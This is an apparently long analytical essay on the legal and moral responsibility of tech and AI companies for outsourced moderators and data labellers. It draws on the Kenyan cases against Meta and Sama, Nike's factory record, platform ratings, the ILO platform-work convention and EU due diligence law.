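### Meta in the Kenyan courts

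Kenyan judges have had to decide whether a buyer is answerable to people it never hired. Nothias gives the history in *Jurisdiction over Meta Inc. in Kenyan Courts*. Daniel Motaung, a moderator whom Sama dismissed after he tried to start a union, sued Sama and Meta in May 2022. Meta asked the labour court to drop it from the case because it is incorporated in the United States and Ireland. Justice Jacob Gakeri refused in February 2023. Motaung's lawyers had argued that Meta offers its products and earns advertising revenue in Kenya, and that it was a party to his employment contract because Sama was its subcontractor.

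By then Meta had decided to close the moderation centre that Sama ran for it in Nairobi. In March 2023, more than 180 moderators sued over the loss of their jobs. They argued that Meta was responsible for their conditions because it benefited from their work and controlled parts of it, according to Otieno, Chukunzira and Saba (2026), in *Accordi poco trasparenti tra Nairobi e le big tech*. They also alleged that Meta had told its next vendor, Majorel, not to hire anyone from Sama. None of those who applied to Majorel got an interview, according to the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *Content moderators filed a lawsuit against Meta alleging unfair termination*. If the allegation is true, Meta would be a joint wrongdoer in that part of the case, in Lepora and Goodin's terms, and not just an accomplice, because it would have planned the exclusion itself.

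Meta replied that it did not employ the moderators. In an interim ruling in June 2023, Justice Byram Ongaya found that Meta was their "true employer", partly because they did the work in Facebook's own software, and ordered it to provide psychiatric care. Foxglove's *Huge ruling in Kenyan court threatens global model of outsourced content moderation* (2023) called the ruling probably the first of its kind anywhere, though Foxglove is a British non-profit that supports the moderators and had reason to be enthusiastic.

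The case then slowed. Mediation under a former chief justice failed that October, and the moderators' lawyer, Mercy Mutemi, accused the firms of stalling. In September 2024 the Court of Appeal upheld an earlier ruling that Meta could face trial, Jacaranda FM's *Kenyan court rules Meta can be sued over moderator sackings* reports. Meta asked the labour court to wait while it sought to take the question of jurisdiction to the Supreme Court, but Justice Mathews Nduma Nderi called the request "misconceived", according to Mwananchi's *Kenyan judge declines to suspend case against Facebook*. In February 2026 he postponed his own decision, which frustrated the moderators, according to allAfrica's *Delay in Meta Moderators Case Sparks Outcry From Petitioners* (2026).

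Ground News reported on 27 April 2026 that the labour court had ruled in favour of 187 former moderators against Meta and Sama (*Court Backs Facebook Moderators in Case Against Meta, Sama*, 2026). The ruling did not end the dispute. In November the Oversight Lab, a Kenyan group that has criticised Meta's outsourcing, was still calling for compensation, and Ngugi still described the litigation as a test of whether Meta can step back from workers it never formally employed. Muthoni reports in *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims* that another 30 former moderators have sued for 3.6 billion shillings, or 120 million each.

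These moderators earned 60,000 shillings a month, about $414 at the time, according to ABC News' *Facebook loses jurisdiction appeal in Kenyan court*. That is more than twice what Sama counted as a living wage in 2022. Their strongest complaints concern eight hours a day of horrific content and the way they lost their jobs. Meta contributed heavily to both, since it supplied the content and the software and closed the centre.

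A separate case shows that a court can treat a vendor's office as the buyer's presence. Two Ethiopians and a Kenyan rights group accuse Meta of amplifying hatred during the war in Tigray. Gathimba (2026) explains in *Meta Returns to Kenya’s High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia* that Kenya's High Court accepted jurisdiction in 2025 because Facebook had a content review centre in Nairobi when they filed their petition. The court treated the centre as Facebook's operation even though Sama staffed it and stopped work there three months after the filing.

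Perrigo (2026) reports in *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits* that Sama announced its liquidation in a letter to creditors. Meta's share of the responsibility now matters more, because moderators who win a judgment against Sama alone may collect little. A buyer that can escape liability by blaming its vendor has an incentive to hire vendors that would go bankrupt under a serious claim. Joint liability would remove that incentive.

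In July 2026 the majority leader of Kenya's National Assembly presented a bill that redefines "employer" and "employee" to cover remote and outsourced workers, according to allAfrica's *Parliament Proposes Law to Recognise Remote Workers* (2026). Formal recognition could help workers who now have no contract, but it could also make the vendor the only employer, which would suit the companies that buy the labour. Gig workers have complained that three clauses of the Business Laws (Amendment) Bill favour foreign investors, according to Kipruto's *How a new bill could deny gig workers employee protections*. Gathimba thinks that a government eager for outsourcing jobs has in effect sided with Meta. Kenyan judges have been more helpful to workers. A ruling welcomed by the country's trade union federation lets outsourced workers join unions and benefit from collective agreements at their workplace,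 according to Omelo and Nyarianya's *COTU hails landmark court ruling protecting outsourced workers*.

### American cases

The largest American payment came from a settlement. In 2020 Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to US moderators who had brought a class action over repeated exposure to graphic material, according to the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *Kenya appellate court rules that Meta can be sued in Kenya*. The settlement left open whether Facebook was legally responsible for the moderators, many of whom worked for outsourcing companies.

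Data workers in the United States have since tended to sue the vendors. Former contractors sued Scale AI in December 2024 and its competitor Surge AI in May 2025, arguing that the companies had misclassified them as independent contractors. Employees have a right to the minimum wage and overtime, and contractors generally don't, so the classification can decide whether an unpaid hour is illegal. But even if the workers won every point, these suits would establish only who the vendors' employees are, and the developers that ordered the tasks could still order them elsewhere.

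American labour law can treat a buyer that shares control over the staff as a joint employer. In January 2024 the National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that oversees union rights, ordered Google to bargain with contractors who worked on YouTube Music through the outsourcing firm Cognizant. A federal appeals court found the dispute moot the following year because the contract had ended, which means a buyer can avoid a final ruling by letting a contract expire.

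Courts must decide whether or not a firm is an employer, but complicity comes in degrees, so legal liability and moral responsibility will often differ. A developer that sets the price, chooses the material and fixes the deadline might persuade a judge that it employs nobody and still bear much of the blame. A buyer might also lose in court over a fault that was almost entirely the vendor's. A firm that says it isn't the legal employer therefore hasn't answered the moral criticism.

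### The firm and its staff

An AI company employs thousands of people, most of whom will never see a labelling contract. It would be strange to hold a cook in the staff canteen responsible for labellers' wages in Nairobi. It is harder to say whether an engineer who trains models on the labels is responsible.

Kutz would probably count the engineer as complicit. He describes an engineer who designs control modules for a large company and has reason to believe that some of them go into land mines. The engineer may dislike the company's aims, but he keeps working with it, and Kutz holds him accountable. Kutz also imagines Miriam, a pacifist whose research in a university laboratory funded by the US Defense Department will probably end up in weapons. She says, "I only work in the lab", and Kutz replies that she can't make sense of what she does there without accepting the project it serves.

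Pauer-Studer doubts that this reply is strong enough. Kutz means that Miriam can't keep up her story psychologically, but some people deceive themselves so well that they wouldn't be troubled. To show that the story is incoherent whatever the speaker feels, Pauer-Studer looks at the standards that define a person's job. A basketball player who commits a foul is still playing basketball, but someone who rejects the game's basic rules is not. Likewise, people in a profession can break some of its rules, but they depend on the principles that make their job what it is. If those principles are corrupt, a person who does the job can't coherently describe it as innocent.

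Her main example is Konrad Morgen, a judge in the SS, the Nazi organisation that ran the concentration camps. Morgen prosecuted camp officers for corruption and unauthorised killings, and he could think of himself as upholding justice. But his office depended on the legal order that authorised the mass murder around him. Low pay is nothing like those crimes, but a conscientious official who enforces bad rules can face a lesser version of his predicament. An auditor at the developer, for example, might punish vendors for breaking the company's code of conduct, which allows a wage of $2. She may do real good by catching forged payslips, but she also helps to present $2 as the proper wage.

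To apply this approach to the developer's staff, we can ask whether someone could do her job well, by the standards of the job, if the labellers earned $3.50. The engineer could, because her models would be no worse. A purchasing manager whose bonus depends on cutting the price of labelling could not, because the $750,000 would count as her failure. She can't plausibly say that wages are none of her business when she is judged on holding down the money that pays them, and the executive who designed the bonus is in an even worse position.

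The engineer still bears some responsibility. On Lawson's view, knowingly taking part is enough, and Donohue would add that going along without objecting can itself be a way of sharing in a wrong. But her share is small and so is her power. The most useful thing she can do is ask what the labellers on her project earn, which would take an afternoon. If she then says publicly that it is too little, the vendor can't fairly give her the reply it would give the firm, because she didn't set the price and may be risking her job by complaining.

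## Whether company criticism and promises have helped workers

An engineer may be entitled to say publicly that the labellers on her project earn too little, but the labellers may still earn $2 an hour a year later. The best evidence on whether such statements change anything comes from the shoe and clothing industries, where campaigners and companies have argued about the treatment of factory workers since the early 1990s. These industries work much like data labelling. Brands order goods from contractors in poorer countries, the contractors set the wages, and the brands can move their orders elsewhere.

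### What Phil Knight said in 1998

On 12 May 1998 Phil Knight, the co-founder and chief executive of Nike, repeated to the National Press Club in Washington the criticism that Nike's products had become "synonymous with slave wages, forced overtime, and arbitrary abuse". *Does Monitoring Improve Labor Standards?* (Locke, Qin and Brause, 2006) presents the line as a lament, but the longer extract in Wilsey and Lichtig's *The Nike Controversy* begins with "It's been said that". Knight blamed much of the controversy on anecdotes that were hard to check, and added that Nike's factories did not have abusive conditions "and really never have", according to CNNfn's *Nike CEO* (1998). Unlike the developer in statement 4, he did not admit to having paid too little.

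Nike promised to set a minimum age for new workers of 18 in shoe factories and 16 in clothing factories. It also said it would apply American standards for indoor air, replace a toxic glue, let in more outside inspectors, and offer workers free classes. None of these changes was a general pay rise, and any extra pay for workers who finished the classes would only be an incentive to study. A 1997 report on Nike's Vietnamese factories had called for the company to stop contractors paying "training" wages below the $45 monthly minimum, and to fine contractors whenever they broke Nike's rules. Neither demand appears among the promises that Wilsey and Lichtig list.

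Nike kept some of its promises. Locke and colleagues report that by 2006 it had raised its age limits and required every footwear supplier to meet American air standards. Other complaints continued. Three years after the speech, the campaign group Global Exchange found that workers still faced intimidation and dismissal if they organised or talked to journalists, according to *Still waiting for Nike to do it*, an article in the activist newspaper Green Left.

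It is hard to credit the speech itself for the changes. The film-maker Michael Moore, whose documentary attacking Knight had come out five weeks earlier, called the changes a partial victory for the campaign. Knight said the controversy had done Nike no material financial harm, but Nike had just reported a 69 percent fall in quarterly earnings, which CNNfn attributed to trouble in Asia and an oversupply of shoes in America. The fall in earnings gave Nike reason to want better publicity, whatever Knight believed about the factories.

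### What Nike's own inspectors found

Nike adopted a code of conduct for its suppliers in 1992. Before that, its managers had argued that the factory workers were not Nike's employees, much as Meta later argued about its moderators. To enforce the code, Nike built up a team of 90 inspectors in 21 countries. It then gave Locke and colleagues its records on more than 800 factories in 51 countries, which let them study whether the inspections had improved anything.

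The records contained two measures of factory conditions. The first was an audit of about 48 hours, in which Nike's inspectors checked more than 80 items and gave a score out of 100. The average for 575 factories was 65, and scores ranged from about 20 to 90. Nike audited 117 of these factories a second time, and their average rose from 64 to 70.

The second measure was a grade from A to D, which local managers based on all the inspections and visits. Nike had graded 763 factories more than once. Between the first grade and the latest, 42 percent stayed the same, 36 percent got worse and only 22 percent improved.

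Locke and colleagues suggest that factories had learned to pass the audit by preparing their documents and perhaps coaching workers, while local managers could see what was happening on the factory floor. The managers may also have become stricter markers over time. The records include no similar factories that Nike left alone, so they can't show what would have happened without inspections. Still, the findings give little support to the idea that a code and inspectors are enough. Washington Monthly quotes Locke's later, blunter verdict that private efforts across several industries had improved labour standards "not by much."

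Factories scored better in countries with stronger legal institutions, and an index of the rule of law alone explained 9 percent of the variation in scores. They also scored better when Nike's staff visited more often, even when the researchers counted only production and quality staff and not inspectors. One explanation is that these visitors helped factories plan their work, which reduced overtime and left more money for wages.

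A later study supports this explanation. In *Does Lean Improve Labor Standards?*, Distelhorst, Hainmueller and Locke followed more than 300 clothing factories in 11 developing countries while Nike promoted lean manufacturing, a way of organising production to cut waste and delay. Breaches of labour standards, mostly on wages and hours, fell by 15 percentage points in factories that adopted it. Health and safety did not improve. For a buyer of data labelling, the closest equivalent would be steadier orders and realistic times per task, which would give vendors less reason to bench people or ask for unpaid hours.

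Locke and colleagues also found that factories that gave more of their capacity to Nike scored lower, perhaps because a factory that serves several brands has to satisfy several sets of inspectors. This could be a problem for vendors like Sama, because a vendor with one dominant client has only that client watching it.

### Wages in Indonesia

The clearest measurement of how outside pressure affected pay comes from Indonesia, where contractors made shoes and clothes for Nike, Reebok and Adidas. In *Improving the Conditions of Workers?*, Harrison and Scorse (2005) used government data on individual factories from 1990 to 1996, when two kinds of pressure were growing.

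Between 1987 and 1995, American groups filed seven petitions asking their government to withdraw Indonesia's trade privileges over violations of labour rights, such as the rights to organise and strike. The Indonesian government made small concessions on unions and concentrated on raising the minimum wage, which doubled in real terms. Raising it also helped to calm a wave of strikes by workers who wanted employers to pay the minimum wage.

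The other pressure came from campaigners and journalists, who concentrated on a few brands and the districts where their contractors worked. To separate the two, Harrison and Scorse compared how much pay rose in different groups of factories. The method, called difference-in-differences, assumes that the groups would have changed by the same amount if only one of them had not come under pressure. Their figures for exporting factories, in average yearly pay at 1996 prices, show how it works:

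| Exporting factories | 1990 | 1996 | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textiles, footwear and clothing | $623 | $886 | $263 |
| Other industries | $824 | $905 | $81 |

In Indonesian manufacturing, pay rose by $182 more in the industries that campaigners criticised than in others. That comparison can't separate the effect of the campaigns from that of a higher minimum wage, because the criticised factories had paid less to begin with and had to raise pay more to reach the minimum. Harrison and Scorse also compared foreign-owned and exporting textile, footwear and clothing factories in the districts that campaigners targeted with similar factories elsewhere. Real wages rose 20 to 25 percent more in the targeted districts. The higher minimum wage separately raised real wages by about 25 percent throughout Indonesian manufacturing.

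An earlier version, *Moving Up or Moving Out?* (Harrison and Scorse, 2004), estimated that the law and the campaigns together raised unskilled workers' pay at targeted factories by up to 50 percent. A worker whose pay was worth $100 in 1990 would have been earning about $125 because of the law alone, and up to $150 because of both.

These gains came before Knight's 1998 speech, since the data stop in 1996. In that year Knight was telling newspapers and shareholders that Nike's contractors already paid about double the minimum wage. ProPublica and The Oregonian found four reports from 1994 to 2001, some of them Nike's own, in which average pay in Indonesia was never more than 37 percent above the minimum. Wages therefore rose while Nike was denying that there was a problem. Nike's 1992 code may have contributed, but it applied to all suppliers, so it doesn't easily explain why pay rose faster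 in the districts that campaigners chose.

### What the raises cost in jobs

Campaigns that raise wages can also destroy jobs, as Zwolinski and Powell warned. In the final version of *Multinationals and Anti-Sweatshop Activism*, Harrison and Scorse (2010) found that targeted firms invested less and made smaller profits, and that small factories were more likely to close. They found no significant effect on employment, because the surviving factories hired more people. The minimum wage did reduce employment.

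Makioka (2021), in *The impact of anti‐sweatshop activism on employment*, disputes the result on the campaigns. Makioka argues that the targeted firms differed from those Harrison and Scorse compared them with, and builds a comparison group whose employment had previously followed the same path. On this comparison, employment at targeted firms fell by 29.8 percent, according to Mahmood and Powell (2024), in *No Sweat?*

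The dispute matters to workers. Suppose that 100 people each earn $100. If pay rises by 25 percent and nobody loses a job, their total earnings rise from $10,000 to $12,500. If 30 of them lose their jobs, the other 70 earn $8,750. But Makioka's estimate also covers jobs lost because firms began to obey the minimum wage, so it may be fairer to compare it with the combined 50 percent rise. The 70 workers would then earn $10,500, slightly more than the original 100 did, but 30 people would have lost their jobs.

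The free-market economists Mahmood and Powell also cite two newer studies. One estimates that employment in Bangladesh's garment industry fell by more than 28 percent after the Rana Plaza factory disaster, when many multinationals agreed to buy only from factories that had joined one of two safety accords. The accords were meant to prevent deaths, which the employment figure doesn't measure. The other study found that employment fell substantially at suppliers in Costa Rica after multinationals imposed standards on pay and working conditions. Based on a model of the whole economy, it suggests that some low-wage workers gained but most lost.

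The Costa Rican result is more worrying for AI developers because it concerns companies' own standards rather than a campaign or a law. A developer that requires its vendor to pay workers $3.50 an hour should expect job losses unless it also pays the vendor more.

### A wage claim that nobody could check

Since 2021 Nike has said that its suppliers pay, on average, 1.9 times the local minimum wage, nearly the same claim that Knight made in 1996. A reporter from The Oregonian interviewed about 100 Indonesian workers from more than ten factories, and none earned close to that, ProPublica reports. Average pay on payslips from three factories was 1.1 times the minimum at two and 1.4 times at the third. A payroll list from a former supplier in Cambodia showed that only 1 percent of its 3,720 workers earned at least 1.9 times the minimum.

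Nike replied that the figure is a global average and varies by country. The figure covers about 700,000 of the 1.2 million people who make Nike's products, and Nike doesn't disclose which factories it leaves out. The average may well be accurate, but a worker in Jakarta can't use it to tell whether she is underpaid. Adidas and Puma publish wage data by country, which campaigners say workers can use to press for raises. Nike also says that 66 percent of the workers for whom it has data earn a living wage, up from 53 percent in 2021.

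The Indonesian workers said that forced overtime was no longer a problem, the buildings were clean, pay arrived on time, and managers tended to follow government rules. But one woman who had stitched Nike shoes for 25 years still earned about $300 a month, roughly the local minimum wage. That is close to what one would expect from Knight's promises, which covered air quality and age limits in detail but hardly mentioned wages.

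In 1998 the Californian activist Marc Kasky sued Nike for false advertising over its statements about its factories. Nike argued that the constitutional right to free speech protected the statements because they answered critics on a matter of public interest. The case was settled in 2003, before a court had decided whether the statements were false. Nike did not admit fault, but paid $1.5 million towards factory monitoring and programmes for workers.

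### Platforms after a published score

Cloud work platforms have changed their rules after outsiders scored them. Alongside its 2025 scores, Fairwork counted 56 changes that eight platforms had made since its 2023 report, compared with 17 in the previous round. The Egyptian freelance site Elharefa made 14 and raised its score from 1 to 8. Remotasks made 11, Terawork nine, ComeUp seven, Prolific five, Translated and SoyFreelancer four each, and Appen two.

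Some of the changes affect pay directly. Prolific now pays people for the tests it uses to select them for studies, and Appen has cut the number of unpaid assessments. Remotasks says that its rates now include a base payment for the time spent loading and reading a task, and that it moves people to a second project when the first runs out of work. Terawork lets workers report clients who offer less than the local minimum wage, and penalises those clients.

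Many of the other changes are new sentences in a platform's terms, such as a promise to consult workers or a statement that they may join a union. These are useful because workers can quote them in a dispute, but they may change little by themselves. Mahmoud (a pseudonym), an Egyptian student who translates and programs through Elharefa, told Fairwork that the site still had no effective way to settle disputes, though he may have been describing the site before the new rules.

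Fairwork estimates that the changes will affect more than two million people, but it reached that figure by adding up registered accounts, many of which are probably idle. A count of new rules also can't show whether anyone's income rose. There is better evidence that Sama raised pay in 2023, because some of its workers confirmed it.

Fairwork recorded no changes by the other eight platforms in the 2025 ratings. Seven of them scored 2 or less, including Amazon Mechanical Turk, which scored 0. Clickworker, which scored 1, has signed the Crowdsourcing Code of Conduct, a voluntary set of standards that gives workers access to an independent office for complaints. Low scores seem to lead to changes at platforms that are willing to talk to researchers, which likely cared more about their reputation to begin with.

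### What AI developers put in writing

Buyers have made written promises too. In 2022 the Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include large AI developers, published guidelines for buying data labelling. Under these, buyers should pay every worker at least a local living wage, test each project on a small scale first, choose suitable workers, and give them clear instructions and a way to ask questions. DeepMind (now Google DeepMind) tried out the guidelines in its own research projects. The partnership's published account of the trial describes how the laboratory changed its procedures, which is useful to other buyers, but includes no measurement of workers' pay before and after. The trial also did not cover the much larger amount of rating work that Google ordered through vendors such as Appen.

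These guidelines are stricter than most company policies because they call for a living wage. Supplier codes at large technology firms generally require vendors to obey local laws on wages and hours. If the legal minimum where the labeller lives is $2 an hour or less, the vendor in the invented case can comply fully with such a code. Companies commit to even less in their modern slavery statements. British law requires large companies to publish one every year, but the statements concern forced labour and trafficking, and a company can comply by stating that it has taken no steps against either.

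Anthropic goes somewhat further. The 2025 system cards for its Claude models, which describe how it built and tested them, commit the company to using only data work platforms that share its belief in fair and ethical pay and follow safe workplace practices. This commitment doesn't depend on the local legal minimum, but it includes no wage figure, and workers who label data for a client they can't identify have no way of knowing that it applies to them.

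Outsiders can check very little of this. To test the claim about fair pay, they would need to know which platforms Anthropic uses, what it pays them and what the workers receive. Nike's critics knew which factories to visit, but large buyers of data work often keep their vendors' names secret, and secrecy agreements prevent many workers from disclosing these details.

### Why being caught matters more than promising

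Harrison and Scorse's 2004 paper contains a simple model that helps explain why some promises work better than others. In the model, a firm deciding whether to pay the minimum wage compares what it saves by underpaying with what it risks. Harrison and Scorse point out that a firm facing a campaign makes the same kind of choice. Let *S* be the yearly saving from underpaying, *p* the chance that somebody exposes it, and *F* the extra loss from exposure, such as a fine or lost customers. A firm that is caught also has to start paying properly, so underpaying is profitable whenever (1 − *p*) × *S* is greater than *p* × *F*.

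The developer in the invented case buys 500,000 hours of labelling a year and saves up to $750,000 by leaving its workers $1.50 an hour short of a living wage. If the chance of exposure is one in ten, underpaying makes financial sense unless exposure would cost more than $6.75 million. If the chance is one in two, that threshold falls to $750,000.

A public promise mostly affects *F*, since a firm caught breaking its word looks worse than one that never gave it. A promise can therefore constrain a firm, as long as *p* is not close to zero. Publishing prices, naming vendors and letting a union see the payslips all raise *p*. The model leaves out managers who would pay properly anyway, and there are surely some. But it fits the case of Sama, which kept its promise of a living wage only after researchers had seen the payslips.

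Workers' organisations can raise pay, because their members know what they earn and can protest when it is too little. Google's American raters at Appen won their raise by organising, though Google never admitted that the old rate was wrong. The raise lasted only until Google changed vendors, so it was less secure than a legal minimum covering all of them would have been. Workers on Mechanical Turk have a more modest tool, a browser plug-in called Turkopticon, which lets them rate the people who post tasks and warn one another about those who don't pay.

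### The convention on platform work

The International Labour Organization (ILO) adopted Convention 193 on 12 June 2026 by 406 votes to 8, with 36 abstentions. According to Human Rights Watch (2026), it is the first binding global standard for platform work and covers content moderation and data labelling.

Every platform worker, whether or not the law considers them an employee, is to have rights that include joining a union and bargaining collectively, protection from discrimination and forced labour, and a safe working environment. Platforms must pay on time, explain any deductions, and tell workers how automated systems judge their work. If such a system leads to non-payment or a closed account, the worker can ask for a written explanation and a review that involves a human. Alejandra, the Peruvian worker who waited four months for Appen to explain why it had deactivated her account,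 would have had a much stronger case under this rule.

The convention's protection on pay is weaker. Employees must receive at least the minimum wage, excluding tips, and have their work expenses covered in line with national law. For people who aren't employees, governments need only consider whether a minimum wage should apply. Most workers on cloud work platforms are officially self-employed, so the convention doesn't guarantee them a minimum rate. But it requires governments to classify workers by what they actually do, whatever their contracts say, so some cloud workers could be reclassified as employees.

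According to Eurofound (2026), the EU's agency for research on working conditions, platforms can't escape these duties by hiring through intermediaries or operating from another country, and governments must set out what platforms and intermediaries are jointly responsible for. But an AI developer that buys labels from an outsourcing company isn't obviously a platform or an intermediary, so national laws will probably determine whether the convention applies to such buyers.

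During the negotiations, employers' representatives and a few governments argued for more flexible rules, while workers' representatives and most governments wanted stronger protection. Technology firms were not represented separately, because employers negotiate at the ILO as a single group. Employers' delegates vote alongside governments and workers, and there were only eight votes against the final text, so few of them can have opposed it. The negotiators ran out of time to finish a recommendation that would have given governments detailed guidance.

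The United States, where most of the big AI developers are based, voted against the convention, and the United Kingdom abstained. Indonesia, Mexico and Spain were among the countries in favour. A vote in favour does not bind a country until it ratifies the convention. ILO conventions normally come into force a year after the second ratification, so this one could not bind anybody before the middle of 2027 and has had little chance to improve pay so far. National campaigners can already use it, though, as Indonesian strikers used a minimum wage that many employers were ignoring. In 1995 fewer than 40 percent of Indonesian-owned factories paid their production workers the legal minimum on average, compared with 70 percent of foreign-owned ones.

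### The European directive on due diligence

The EU's Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive, adopted in 2024, could reach buyers more directly than any other law. It requires large companies to look for human rights abuses among their suppliers, including those outside Europe, and to act on what they find.

Business groups complained that the directive would be expensive and would put European firms at a disadvantage, and the American oil company ExxonMobil campaigned openly against it. They got much of what they wanted in December 2025, when the European Parliament and the member states agreed to limit the directive to EU companies with more than 5,000 employees and a turnover above €1.5 billion, and to non-EU companies with sales above €1.5 billion within the EU. The agreement also postponed the directive's application to 2029 and dropped a common European rule on when victims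 could sue.

The directive should still cover the largest buyers of data labelling. Smaller developers will be able to keep relying on their supplier codes, and workers will depend on national law for compensation. In terms of Harrison and Scorse's model, the directive should make it more likely that underpayment of a large buyer's labellers is discovered, but the 2025 changes reduced what the buyer stands to lose when that happens.
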